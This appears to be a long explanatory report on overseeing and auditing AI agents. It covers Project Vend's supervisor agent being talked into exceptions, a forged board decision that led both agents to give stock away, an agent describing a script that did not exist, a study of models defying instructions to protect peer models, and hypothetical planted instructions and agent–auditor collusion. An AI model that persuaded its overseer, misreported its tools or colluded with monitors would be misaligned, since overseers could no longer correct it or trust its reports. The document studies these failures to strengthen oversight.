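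Michigan has since made some of the repairs permanent. Trained staff now decide every fraud case, as the agency explained in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). State law also forbids a fraud finding based only on a mismatch detected by a computer, and lawmakers have cut the penalties.

### What carries over to AI monitors

The most useful lesson for operators of AI monitors is probably that few complaints do not mean few mistakes. Claimants had resolved only 4,955 fraud cases through appeals, about 7 per cent of the total, and most of the findings that nobody appealed were wrong. A proper investigation of 20 randomly chosen decisions by the computer could have been expected to find about 17 errors, at trivial expense for a $47 million system. Operators of AI monitors could run the same check, provided that reviewers do not simply reapply the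 monitor's rules, as Michigan's staff did.

Other lessons apply less well to language models because MiDAS followed fixed rules. Once the agency knew it was wrong to treat silence as fraud, it could find all the cases decided that way. A language model might judge two similar cases differently and give a plausible but false reason for each, so its errors would be harder to trace. It could also read a claimant's explanation, which MiDAS ignored unless she had ticked "Other", but it might still misjudge her intent or be misled by a dishonest claimant.

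The accused also differ, since a software agent won't miss a notice by moving house or leaving its post unopened, and losing points is not obviously comparable to losing wages. These differences matter less if the agent works for someone, because a person whose AI agent is fined loses real money and would need to hear about the accusation in time to contest it.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would take over decisions on public tenders. Diella had started that year as an assistant on the government's online portal, where it helped people obtain official documents. The National Agency for Information Society, a state body, developed it with help from Microsoft. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Diella's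 title is not evidence that it has decided any tenders, and its work on the portal gave it no power over bidders. If it gains that power, losing bidders will need a person or a court that can reverse its decisions, and someone independent will have to check the agency that maintains it.

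## AI supervisors that give way to the agents they supervise

MiDAS ignored most of the information claimants gave it. A supervisor built on a language model can have the opposite weakness, because it reads whatever the supervised agent writes, and the agent may persuade it to agree. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into this problem in a small shop at its San Francisco office.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent called Claudius, a modified version of Claude, ran a shop. Staff asked it for products on Slack, and it found suppliers and set prices. Claudius lost money in the first phase, partly because it handed out discounts indiscriminately. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI-run businesses, gave Claudius a boss.

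### A chief executive for the shop

The boss was a second agent, Seymour Cash, whose title was chief executive. It set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the two agents. In one message, Seymour Cash stated that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no item could be priced at a margin below 50 per cent.

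| | After Seymour Cash arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down by about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |
| Requests to treat customers leniently | Over 100 refused, about eight times as many approved |

Seymour Cash therefore approved about 89 per cent of the requests. That rate alone doesn't prove Seymour Cash was too lenient, since a shop should grant a refund when an order never arrives. The rise in refunds and credits is more worrying, because the shop loses the whole price rather than the part it loses on a discount. On a $10 item, a 20 per cent discount costs $2 and a full refund costs $10. Cutting 100 such discounts to 20 would save $160, but an increase from 8 refunds to 24 would cancel the saving. Anthropic gives only the proportions, so nobody outside the company can work out the net effect.

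The shop started to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the chief executive. It largely credits procedures. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, which led to higher prices and longer waits but more realistic quotes. It could also see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering.

Even the fall in discounts may have had little to do with supervision. Anthropic says that better prompts helped curb discounts and that staff were growing tired of asking for them. Newer models also replaced the original one during the second phase. With so many changes and no unsupervised shop for comparison, it is impossible to tell from the figures how much Seymour Cash contributed.

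### How the two agents came to agree

In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview from June 2026, Andon Labs founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund explained how the supervision broke down. They had prompted Seymour Cash to put profit first, and it started out strict. Then Claudius would describe a customer's difficult situation and suggest a discount, and Seymour Cash would agree to an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two agents largely agreed on whatever they were discussing.

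Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes a deployment in which a chief executive agent supervised Claudius and another agent for months. Andon Labs never saw either agent overrule or sidestep the chief executive, and Claudius had no need to. An operator who checked only whether the agents followed orders would have found nothing wrong.

The agents also talked when they had no business to discuss. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the pair had chatted all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". This used up computing time and filled the supervisor's context (the text available to a model when it responds) with the agents' messages. Petersson suspects that both models were still helpful assistants, and that hours of talking to each other brought this out despite the prompt.

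Some evidence suggests that the length of a conversation is not what matters. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) cites a study by Temkit of 84,088 calls to 12 models. It found that the models' judgements drifted towards the tone of the preceding conversation. The drift was no larger after 50 turns than after five. But an all-night exchange is much longer than 50 turns, and two agents that answer each other may behave differently from one that reads a fixed history.

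A simpler explanation is that both agents ran on the same model, which Anthropic says is why Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead, and another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Models may also take each other's side. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that the models tested sometimes went against instructions in order to protect other models.

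Some of this may already have changed. Backlund said in the interview that the latest models divided the work better, with Seymour Cash handling new projects and Claudius the daily requests, and that Claudius needed less supervision because it had become less inclined to quote low prices. Instructions could still fail simply because they came too late. Seymour Cash once told Claudius not to buy something, but Claudius had already begun the checkout and read the message only after placing the order.

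### A forged board decision

A supervisor can also give up its authority. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal let Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom, where nearly 70 journalists could talk to it. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) reports that the first version, which had no supervisor, gave away nearly all its stock and ended more than $1,000 in the red. After a week, Anthropic replaced it with a version that had a newer model and Seymour Cash as supervisor. Claudius then began refusing requests for price cuts.

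A reporter responded by posting forged minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour Cash's power to approve decisions and told the business to stop selling for profit. Claudius warned Seymour Cash that the minutes looked fake. Seymour Cash answered that its authority stood until someone proved otherwise, and that one of four named people had to confirm the meeting before Claudius acted on the minutes. But after more discussion with Claudius, Seymour Cash accepted the supposed decision, and everything in the machine became free.

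Both agents had identified the forgery, and asking for confirmation was the right response. But the requirement to get confirmation existed only in their conversation, so they could drop it there too. The Controller in the simulated market of competing firms could take only the steps listed in its rules, and no document from a firm could have changed its powers. Anthropic and Andon Labs could have protected Seymour Cash's position in a similar way, by making it a setting outside the chat that only their own staff could change.

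Before Seymour Cash started as chief executive, Claudius held a vote in Anthropic's office to choose the new executive's name. Claudius got confused about what the vote was for and announced that an employee had won the job. The people running the experiment had to take the job back.

The newsroom trial is a single case, and the journalists were trying hard to break the system. The head of the Anthropic team behind the experiment told the newspaper that this model had fewer guardrails than those available to Claude's users. He and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as its context filled up, which could explain why a safeguard the agents had just agreed on did not last.

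### What a cheap monitor can see

Andon Labs also ran separate AI models that watched the agents, without managing them, to report obvious misconduct as it happened. In August 2025 the company had seven vending machines, few enough for its staff to read almost every conversation with a customer. It used the monitors because the agents also wrote to each other, reasoned in text and used software tools, which produced more material than people could read.

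To save money, each monitoring model read only a short stretch of messages at a time. The stretches overlapped, so that a boundary would not separate messages that belonged together. Andon Labs does not give their length, but an example shows how much this can save. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 messages and the monitor reads 20 at a time, with an overlap of five. It needs 67 readings and gets through about 1,300 messages in total, counting repeats. If it reread the whole history each time, it would get through about 34,500, or roughly 26 times as many. (Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which would narrow the gap.)

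The saving makes monitoring less accurate. Andon Labs says these monitors often lacked the context to tell whether an agent was telling the truth. One agent told Backlund that it used a script to fill an Amazon shopping basket for a person to approve. When he questioned this, it gave the script's name and inputs. The script did not exist. Backlund was suspicious because he knew which tools the agent had, but a monitor that read only those messages would have seen a detailed and consistent explanation.

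Andon Labs periodically gave a reasoning model much longer sections of the record to catch problems that were not visible in the short stretches. This could reveal a contradiction between distant messages, but only after the agent had acted. The company relied on people for the most serious actions. A customer who had copied an employee's Slack profile persuaded one agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went through because a person still had to approve each purchase.

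That safeguard becomes more expensive as the business grows. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Andon Labs was running shops and cafés in which a lead agent supervised others that handled purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. Petersson, of Andon Labs, told the magazine that there was no human decision-maker. In the podcast interview that month, Backlund said that he and his colleagues skimmed the logs, sometimes had models read them, and were probably missing some things.

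### Letting the audited agent reply

Andon Labs' experience cannot show how often an agent persuades its supervisor to change a decision, because nobody recorded what the supervisor would have decided without the agent's persuasion. The writer Rohit Krishnan tried to measure this in May 2026. His Strange Loop Canon blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes 150 cases involving purchases, exceptions to access rules, and disclosures in model cards, the documents that describe an AI model's performance and limits.

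In each case, an AI agent made a decision and submitted evidence that Krishnan had designed to fall just short of what the policy required. An AI auditor gave a private first verdict. In most versions the agent then replied, and the auditor gave a final verdict. A scorer checked whether the reply contained any new evidence.

In one case, an agent wanted to certify a model that had passed its overall test but performed worse for a group of small businesses. The policy treated such a weakness as important unless the agent had disclosed it or had an approved way to handle it. The auditor correctly objected that the evidence did not settle this. The agent conceded, but argued for certifying the model with a disclosure and leaving the rest to later testing.

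| Version | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | False approvals | 0 of 25 |
| Reply | Approvals won without new evidence | 12% |
| Reply, with an instruction to stay independent | Approvals won without new evidence | 4% |

The last two rows include only cases in which the auditor first objected and then approved the decision, with or without caveats, although the agent had supplied no new evidence. These auditors had therefore noticed the problem, as Claudius and Seymour Cash had noticed the forged minutes. Krishnan compares his auditors to Gujarat's, but his had no fee to lose by objecting.

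These numbers are small. If the true rate without a reply were also 12 per cent, a sample of 25 cases would still contain no false approvals about one time in 24. Krishnan does not give the size of the other groups. If each of the 150 cases ran once, at most 125 included a reply. If those were split evenly between the groups, the fall from 12 to 4 per cent would be a difference of about five cases, which could easily be chance. The post has not been peer-reviewed and does not name the models.

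A second problem is that approval was the wrong answer in every case. An auditor that never changed its verdict would have scored perfectly, but it would also have rejected agents with a good explanation, which is roughly what MiDAS did to claimants. Testing an auditor properly would require a mix of cases in which the reply should change the verdict and cases in which it should not.

The failures that remained after the instruction were all in model-card disclosures, especially where the agent could read the auditor's full reasoning. This makes accountability difficult because, under the first of the four tests drawn from Bovens, a monitor must give reasons, and the agent can learn from them exactly which objection it has to overcome. Keeping the reasons secret would make the auditor harder to persuade, but it would also prevent an honest agent from answering a mistaken objection.

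### Leniency without an argument

An auditor's standards can also shift when nobody is arguing with it. Mazaheri and Mazaheri gave models step-by-step maths solutions that people had already confirmed were correct, so any error a model reported was a false alarm. In some runs, the context already contained an exchange in which the model had audited and then repaired a different solution. In others, it contained an equally long exchange about an unrelated task.

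| Model | False alarms with no earlier exchange | Effect of an earlier audit, compared with an unrelated exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% | −4.0 percentage points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% | −3.6 points |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% | −8.8 points |

The researchers repeated the test with five wordings of the instructions. False alarms fell for every model under every wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 points.

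Fewer false alarms could mean that the models had become better at telling good solutions from bad ones, or only that they had become more reluctant to object. Suppose an auditor rates its suspicion from 0 to 10 and reports anything above 5. If it starts reporting only ratings above 6, it will raise fewer false alarms but also miss more real errors. To distinguish the two explanations, Mazaheri and Mazaheri also tested the models on incorrect solutions. They found that the threshold for objecting had moved. They did not detect any improvement in the models' ability to tell good solutions from bad, but their test for this was less sensitive than their test for a change in threshold.

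Greater leniency may have been an improvement in this setting. The researchers checked 50 false alarms by hand and judged 82 per cent of them simply wrong, and one model was objecting to more than two thirds of correct solutions. Leniency would be less useful in a more accurate auditor. Operators who want to avoid the effect can start each audit with an empty context. This takes little effort, but it prevents the auditor from learning from earlier cases.

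### When a verdict may change

Krishnan proposes a rule for auditors that have objected to a decision because the evidence does not meet some requirement. The auditor may then approve the decision only if the agent supplies admissible evidence that meets the requirement, or if the auditor explicitly drops the requirement and explains why.

In the newsroom, this rule would have kept the machine charging for its goods, because Seymour Cash had required one of four people to confirm the board meeting and nothing in the newspaper's account suggests that anyone did. Claudius's requests for discounts are harder to decide, because a customer's difficult situation may well be new information. The rule would help there only if the shop had also decided what counted as proof of that situation.

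Krishnan acknowledges that the rule is very strict. Someone has to foresee the requirements and the kinds of evidence that could meet them, and an operator who could do that might not need a language model to judge the cases. The rule also blocks some legitimate changes of mind, because an agent may point out that the auditor misread a table, or analyse the same figures in a better way, without adding any evidence.

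The second option allows for those cases, but an agent that can persuade an auditor to approve a decision may also be able to persuade it to drop a requirement. The rule would also miss an auditor that had become lenient before its first verdict, because there would be no objection to withdraw. Its practical advantage is that the auditor must give a written reason for every reversal. If about one contested case in eight ended in an unsupported reversal, as in Krishnan's experiment, a person could find most of the bad approvals by reading only the cases in which the auditor had changed its mind.

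## Grading how independent an AI auditor is

Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. An auditor on a different model might avoid that problem but still depend on the audited company for its fee or for the records it reads. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) criticizes auditors' professional codes for considering only people and money, and for treating an auditor as either independent or not. It proposes grading each audit from 0 to 3 on three separate scales.

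| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology it shares with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators, who review their own work | Same model version, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or the provider |
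| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | A different company's model and tools, with at most a shared cloud | A provider that invents records before sealing them |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, that appoints and pays the auditor | No shared AI component, and separate access to the data | Someone who breaks the secure hardware |

Grade 2 on evidence requires the system to sign its records and give a fingerprint of them to an outside witness, so that later changes can be detected. Grade 3 also requires the agent to run on secure hardware that certifies which program produced each record. A company that will not disclose its technology gets at most 1 on that scale. The same scales apply when an AI agent audits a company, but only a named person may sign the opinion.

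The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints an auditor that runs on the same model as the agent it audits and relies on that agent's account of what it did, the audit earns 3 for control but 0 overall. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that a company seeking an undeserved pass needs only one weakness. A captured auditor will approve anything, an auditor with the same model will miss the faults the agent misses, and altered records can support any account of what happened.

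The grades measure only independence. An auditor with top grades could still ask the wrong questions, or could defer to an agent's reply as Krishnan's auditors did.

### How much a second reviewer adds

The technology scale is about correlated failure, in which two systems miss the same faults because they share a model, tools or data. Suppose an agent and its auditor each miss a fault with probability *p*. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Then

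chance that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

Dividing by *p* gives the share of the agent's missed faults that the auditor misses too. The auditor catches the rest, which comes to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). With *p* = 0.2:

| Correlation | Both miss | Agent's missed faults that the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A related formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent reviewers that *n* correlated ones are worth:

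effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Nine reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent reviewers. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more can never bring the total above two.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven companies. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

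The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those items. Three other sets of questions gave effective numbers between 2.0 and 2.5. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

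Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, but this explains only part of the result. On items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine models still counted as 2.67. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would count as between 4.0 and 5.8.

Among Kohli's judges, errors by two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for models from different companies. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the closest at 0.60. Using another company's model for the auditor may therefore add less independence than the technology scale's step from grade 1 to grade 2 implies. It could still help avoid problems from shared tools or safeguards, which Kohli's judges did not use. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that much of the correlation remains with different vendors, and they want a program with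 fixed rules to handle the most important checks.

### Whether more reviewers help

Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that some faults fool every reviewer who shares a component, and that reviewers miss other faults independently. With a miss rate of 10 per cent and a correlation of 0.44, about 4.6 per cent of faults then get past all of these reviewers, however many there are. Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, pointed out that the same correlation could arise if faults simply varied in difficulty.

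| Reviewers | Faults that escape if some fool everyone | Faults that escape if difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The correlation between pairs of reviewers cannot show which account is right, but Kohli's panel of nine was large enough for a rough test. Its members were wrong on 32.5 per cent of items on average. If all the reviewers got certain items wrong and their other errors were independent, all nine should have been wrong on about 16 per cent of items and all nine right on about 12 per cent. If difficulty varied smoothly, the figures should have been about 5 and 29 per cent. The actual figures were 5.1 and 29 per cent, which closely fits varying difficulty.

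Extra reviewers from different companies may catch more faults than Ghanem and Al-Bander's model implies, if one objection is enough to trigger a closer look. That rule would also produce more false alarms. Extra copies of a single model may help less, because a trick that works on one copy probably works on all of them.

### Where the 5.9 per cent comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their scales to an imaginary agent that matches invoices against orders and deliveries and flags anything odd. They consider four faults that the agent has missed or hidden: an instruction in a supplier's note that stops the agent from raising a problem, a duplicate invoice with altered payee details, a log that an operator rewrites afterwards, and secret coordination between the agent and the auditor's agent.

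The chance that an audit surfaces a fault is the product of three numbers:

- the chance that the auditor reports what it finds, set at 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1 for control grades 0 to 3
- the chance that it catches the fault, which works out at 9.9, 29.0, 50.9 and 85.9 per cent for technology grades 0 to 3
- 1 if the records could reveal the fault, and 0 if they could not

There are two exceptions. A fixed-rule program always catches the duplicate invoice, and sealed records always expose a rewritten log.

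| Audit | Grades (control, technology, evidence) | Planted instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model, sealed records | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different technology, secure hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
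| Outside firm, different vendor, sealed records | 2, 2, 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 90% | 45.8% |
| Regulator's auditor, different technology, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The conventional internal audit, in the first row, reports 5.9 per cent (0.6 × 9.9 per cent) of the faults it could in principle see. Nobody measured this in a real audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed a reporting rate of 0.6 and that 90 per cent of a same-model auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the agent. When they varied both assumptions, the result ranged from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent.

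It could be higher still. The 90 per cent figure implies a correlation of about 0.89, twice what Kohli found between models from the same company. With Kohli's 0.44, the internal audit would surface about 30 per cent. Even that may be too high, because two copies of one model with the same prompts are probably more alike than Kohli's pairs were.

The zeros would stay the same if either number changed, but they depend on the assumption that ordinary logs can never reveal tampering. An auditor who compared the agent's log with the bank's payment records might well detect it. The calculation also leaves out any checks by the human team. It has no penalty for false alarms, so an auditor that flagged every invoice would look excellent.

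### Testing the lowest-grade rule

Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the rule on all 64 combinations of grades. They compared each overall grade with the audit's chance of exposing the fault it handled worst, since a cheat would choose that fault. On a common scale, the lowest grade overstated the audit's protection in 27 per cent of combinations, the average of the three grades in 92 per cent, and their product in 16 per cent. However, the product understated protection more often than the lowest grade did.

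The rule can still rank audits wrongly. The internal team with different technology gets an overall grade of 1, and its worst result is 0.6 × 85.9, or 51.6 per cent, compared with 0.9 × 50.9, or 45.8 per cent, for the outside firm with 2 on every scale. Among pairs of audits with different overall grades, the higher-graded audit did better in 70.5 per cent, tied in 24.2 per cent and did worse in 5.3 per cent.

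Evidence limits an audit like the weakest link in a chain, because no auditor in the model can find a fault that left no trace. The effects of control and technology multiply, so strength on one can make up for weakness on the other. An audit with grades of 1, 3 and 3 is therefore quite different from one with 1, 1 and 1, and the protocol requires auditors to publish all three grades alongside the lowest. The test relies on the same assumed numbers as the 5.9 per cent figure, so it shows only that the rule mostly agrees with its authors' model.

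### Unaltered records and complete ones

A record can be genuine and still leave things out. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that took fingerprints of public web pages to detect changes. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of each page. For 74 of them, the software had stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. The fingerprints were accurate and no one had tampered with anything, but each covered only what the software had read.

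They therefore want every important record to show whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover, and what it left out and why. They keep this information separate from the evidence grade because a record's completeness doesn't show whether it is genuine.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) lists five things an auditor needs to establish: what the agent did, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the record is trustworthy. In the paper's example, an agent emails a customer's data to someone. The log shows the database query and the email, but not that a policy check blocked an earlier version or that a person approved the second attempt. Without a record of those steps, the auditor cannot tell an approved email from an attempt to get round the policy.

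If a rule requires approval and the log has no field for approvals, the log cannot show whether the agent complied, however many entries it contains. Nian and colleagues give such cases a third verdict, "undecidable", separate from compliance and violation. They leave open how to distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded.

Better records don't have to slow an agent down much. In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Someone still has to decide in advance which fields future auditors will need.

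### Tracing harm to the agent responsible

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) built a system that uses signed records to divide responsibility among agents. Each message lists its author, the earlier messages it acts on and its intended effect, and the author signs it. The system regularly seals a batch of messages with a fingerprint that outsiders can keep. After an accident, the system reruns events without a particular command to see whether the harm would still have occurred. If either of two commands alone would have caused the harm, each command's author gets a responsibility score of one half.

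Causing harm is not enough for blame, however. The agent must also have broken a duty that the operator registered beforehand.

In simulated factory accidents, forged messages did not change the system's verdict when the records were signed. The same forgeries led it to blame an innocent agent in all 450 trials on an unsigned copy of the records. Deleting messages made the verdict less precise, but the system flagged every gap and identified the author of each missing message. It blamed nobody in 300 accidents with no culprit. Language models given the same accidents named a culprit every time, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none".

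Signatures cannot stop a malicious agent that has a valid key. Such an agent can choose to cause harm only after a particular colleague sends a routine message, which makes that colleague a genuine cause of the harm. Du and Chen tried this type of attack 600 times. The innocent colleague became a cause every time, but the system never found it at fault, because it had broken no duty.

That protection depends heavily on how the operator defines the duties. When Du and Chen changed the standard of conduct but not the facts, findings of fault changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. An operator could therefore shift blame without altering any records. Signed records also miss anything the agents arrange elsewhere. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of coordination off the record, the system could no longer trace part of the responsibility, but it did not assign too much to anyone else.

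Exact reruns require fixed models and settings, so the results are less certain for commercial models that run on a provider's servers. Du and Chen have not yet tested the system on real robots. They prove that an auditor limited to the record will either miss some harmful mistakes or sometimes blame an agent that followed its duties, unless the auditor can work out the right answer to the agent's task.

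### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Current rules deal mainly with control, the first of the three scales. In the European Union, some high-risk AI systems will need either an internal assessment or one by an approved outside body. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the internal assessment 1 for control and the outside assessment 3. The 3 seems generous, because companies normally choose and pay the outside body, which fits Ghanem and Al-Bander's description of a 2. The assessment requirements start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

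The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

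Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the audit would earn a 2 for control. The developer could also hire a more lenient firm the next year, as Gujarat's plants could before the reform. The audit provisions do not require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work.

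The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's safety rules, which include following a safety framework that the developer writes itself. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. The state's emergency agency and attorney general receive a redacted report, so in Bovens's terms, the forum that could impose consequences sees less than the auditor it relies on.

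The audit provisions set no specific standard for shared technology or tamper-evident records. An auditor could apparently use the developer's own model to read the developer's logs, which would reduce the overall grade to 0. The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, which may eventually rule this out.

DLA Piper (2026) describes the Act as the only AI law in the country that requires a third-party audit, although New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that California and New York State require large AI developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to commission an audit.

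A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Developers would still hire their own auditors. The government could presumably withdraw a bad auditor's licence, but a similar power made little difference in Gujarat while the plants hired their own auditors.

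## Formal proposals for ending the chain of monitors

A government that licenses auditors adds another monitor to the chain, and somebody then has to check the licensing body. Economists and political scientists have proposed several ways to end the chain. Most of these proposals are small mathematical models or simulations, so readers can usually find the assumption each one depends on.

### Punishing those who let offenders off

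One proposal is to punish those who fail to punish, which makes everyone a monitor. Robert Axelrod simulated this in 1986. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt his simulation and ran it for much longer than 1980s computers allowed.

Axelrod's population has 20 agents. Once a round, each agent has an opportunity to break the rule, and it knows the probability that each other agent will see it do so, which the program picks at random each time from 0 to 100 per cent. Two traits, boldness and vengefulness, determine how an agent behaves, and each is a number from 0 to 1. An agent breaks the rule if its boldness is higher than that probability. Its vengefulness is the probability that it will punish an offender it has seen.

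| Event | Points for the agent that acts | Points for others |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks the rule | +3 | −1 for each of the other 19 |
| An agent punishes an offender | −2 | −9 for the offender |
| An agent punishes a witness who did nothing (second version only) | −2 | −9 for the witness |

A generation lasts four rounds. Agents that scored well above average then leave two copies of themselves, those well below average leave none, and the rest leave one. Traits occasionally change at random during copying.

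In the first version, agents could punish only offenders. Lenient agents didn't lose points by punishing others, so they tended to outscore vengeful ones, and once few agents punished, bold ones did best. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that punishing can spread only to a modest level, even when it privately benefits the punisher. Axelrod then added the penalty for leniency. He ran this version five times, for 100 generations each, and the norm of obeying the rule took hold every time.

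### What happened in longer runs

Galan and Izquierdo ran the second version 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was nearly always in place, as Axelrod had reported, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

The norm fails because it works so well at first. Suppose that every agent always punishes, and that each of them sees a particular violation with probability *s*. The offender gains 3 points and loses 9 × 19 × *s*, or 171*s*, on average. Every other agent loses 1 point from the violation and 2*s* from punishing it. An agent leaves more copies if it outscores the others, so the important figure is the gap between the two:

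offender's advantage = (3 − 171*s*) − (−1 − 2*s*) = 4 − 169*s*

Agents therefore gain from breaking the rule, and come to break it, only when hardly anyone can see them (*s* below 4/169, or about 2.4 per cent).

A witness who does nothing is then as hard to catch as a defector, because Axelrod used the same probability for both. The witness saves 2 points by not punishing. If *s* is 1 per cent, each of the 18 remaining agents has a 1 per cent chance of noticing and deducting 9 points, so the expected loss is 1.62 points. Leniency therefore scores better than punishing, and it spreads. Lenient agents also punish leniency less, which makes it even safer, and eventually boldness scores better again.

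The agents in the simulation often stopped breaking the rule altogether. Vengefulness then had no effect on anyone's score, so it drifted at random from one generation to the next. By the time a bold agent appeared, too few vengeful agents might be left to stop it.

The norm lasted longer when agents had more to gain by breaking it. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for a violation from 3 points to 10, the norm held in almost all runs. Agents now broke the rule even when *s*, the chance of being seen, was as high as 6.5 per cent, so others could more easily see who had failed to punish a violation. Alechina and colleagues' scheme for checking posts likewise needed a few violations to keep its monitors working.

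The norm also collapsed sooner when Galan and Izquierdo made random changes in the traits rarer, or when they used other reasonable methods of choosing which agents to copy. The size of the penalties also mattered. In Axelrod's version, an agent could gain at most 3 points a round by breaking the rule but could lose up to 3,078 for leniency. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the penalty for leniency to a tenth, and did the same to the points an agent lost by imposing it, the norm quickly collapsed.

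This is a problem for the argument that enforcement becomes less burdensome at each level. A penalty for leniency can place little burden on the agent imposing it, but it must still be large enough to outweigh what the witness saves, given the chance that nobody notices. With the smaller penalty of 0.9 points, each agent must have a 12 per cent chance of noticing, and a violation that visible would rarely have been worth committing.

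The simulation also makes the remedy look easier than it is, because a single trait controls how often an agent punishes offenders and how often it punishes lenient witnesses, so no agent can punish offenders without also punishing lenient witnesses. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would be unlikely to last without this link. People in the laboratory don't seem to link the two kinds of punishment, judging by how Cinyabuguma and colleagues' players treated punishers.

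### The same penalties can enforce a harmful rule

A group that reliably punishes leniency may still be enforcing a bad rule. Boyd and Richerson (1992) argued in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* that punishing both offenders and those who fail to punish them can sustain almost any behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group.

Penalizing monitors who fail to punish answers the regress by keeping them at work, but it gives nobody the job of asking whether the rule is worth enforcing. Suppose the four players in the worked example must each burn 10 tokens a round. If someone refuses, another player spends 5 tokens to take 15 from him. If nobody does, the players who failed to punish him each face a penalty of 6, which is more than the 5 they saved. Everyone would be 10 tokens better off each round without the rule, but anyone who resists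 alone loses 15 tokens to save 10. A cartel of AI firms could use penalties in the same way against a member that sold too much.

### Monitors in a circle

In his Nobel lecture, "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?", Leonid Hurwicz suggested bending the chain into a circle. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) describes his proposal as an arrangement in which B monitors A, C monitors how well B monitors A, and A monitors how well C monitors B. Because the circle has no last monitor, everyone in it is monitored.

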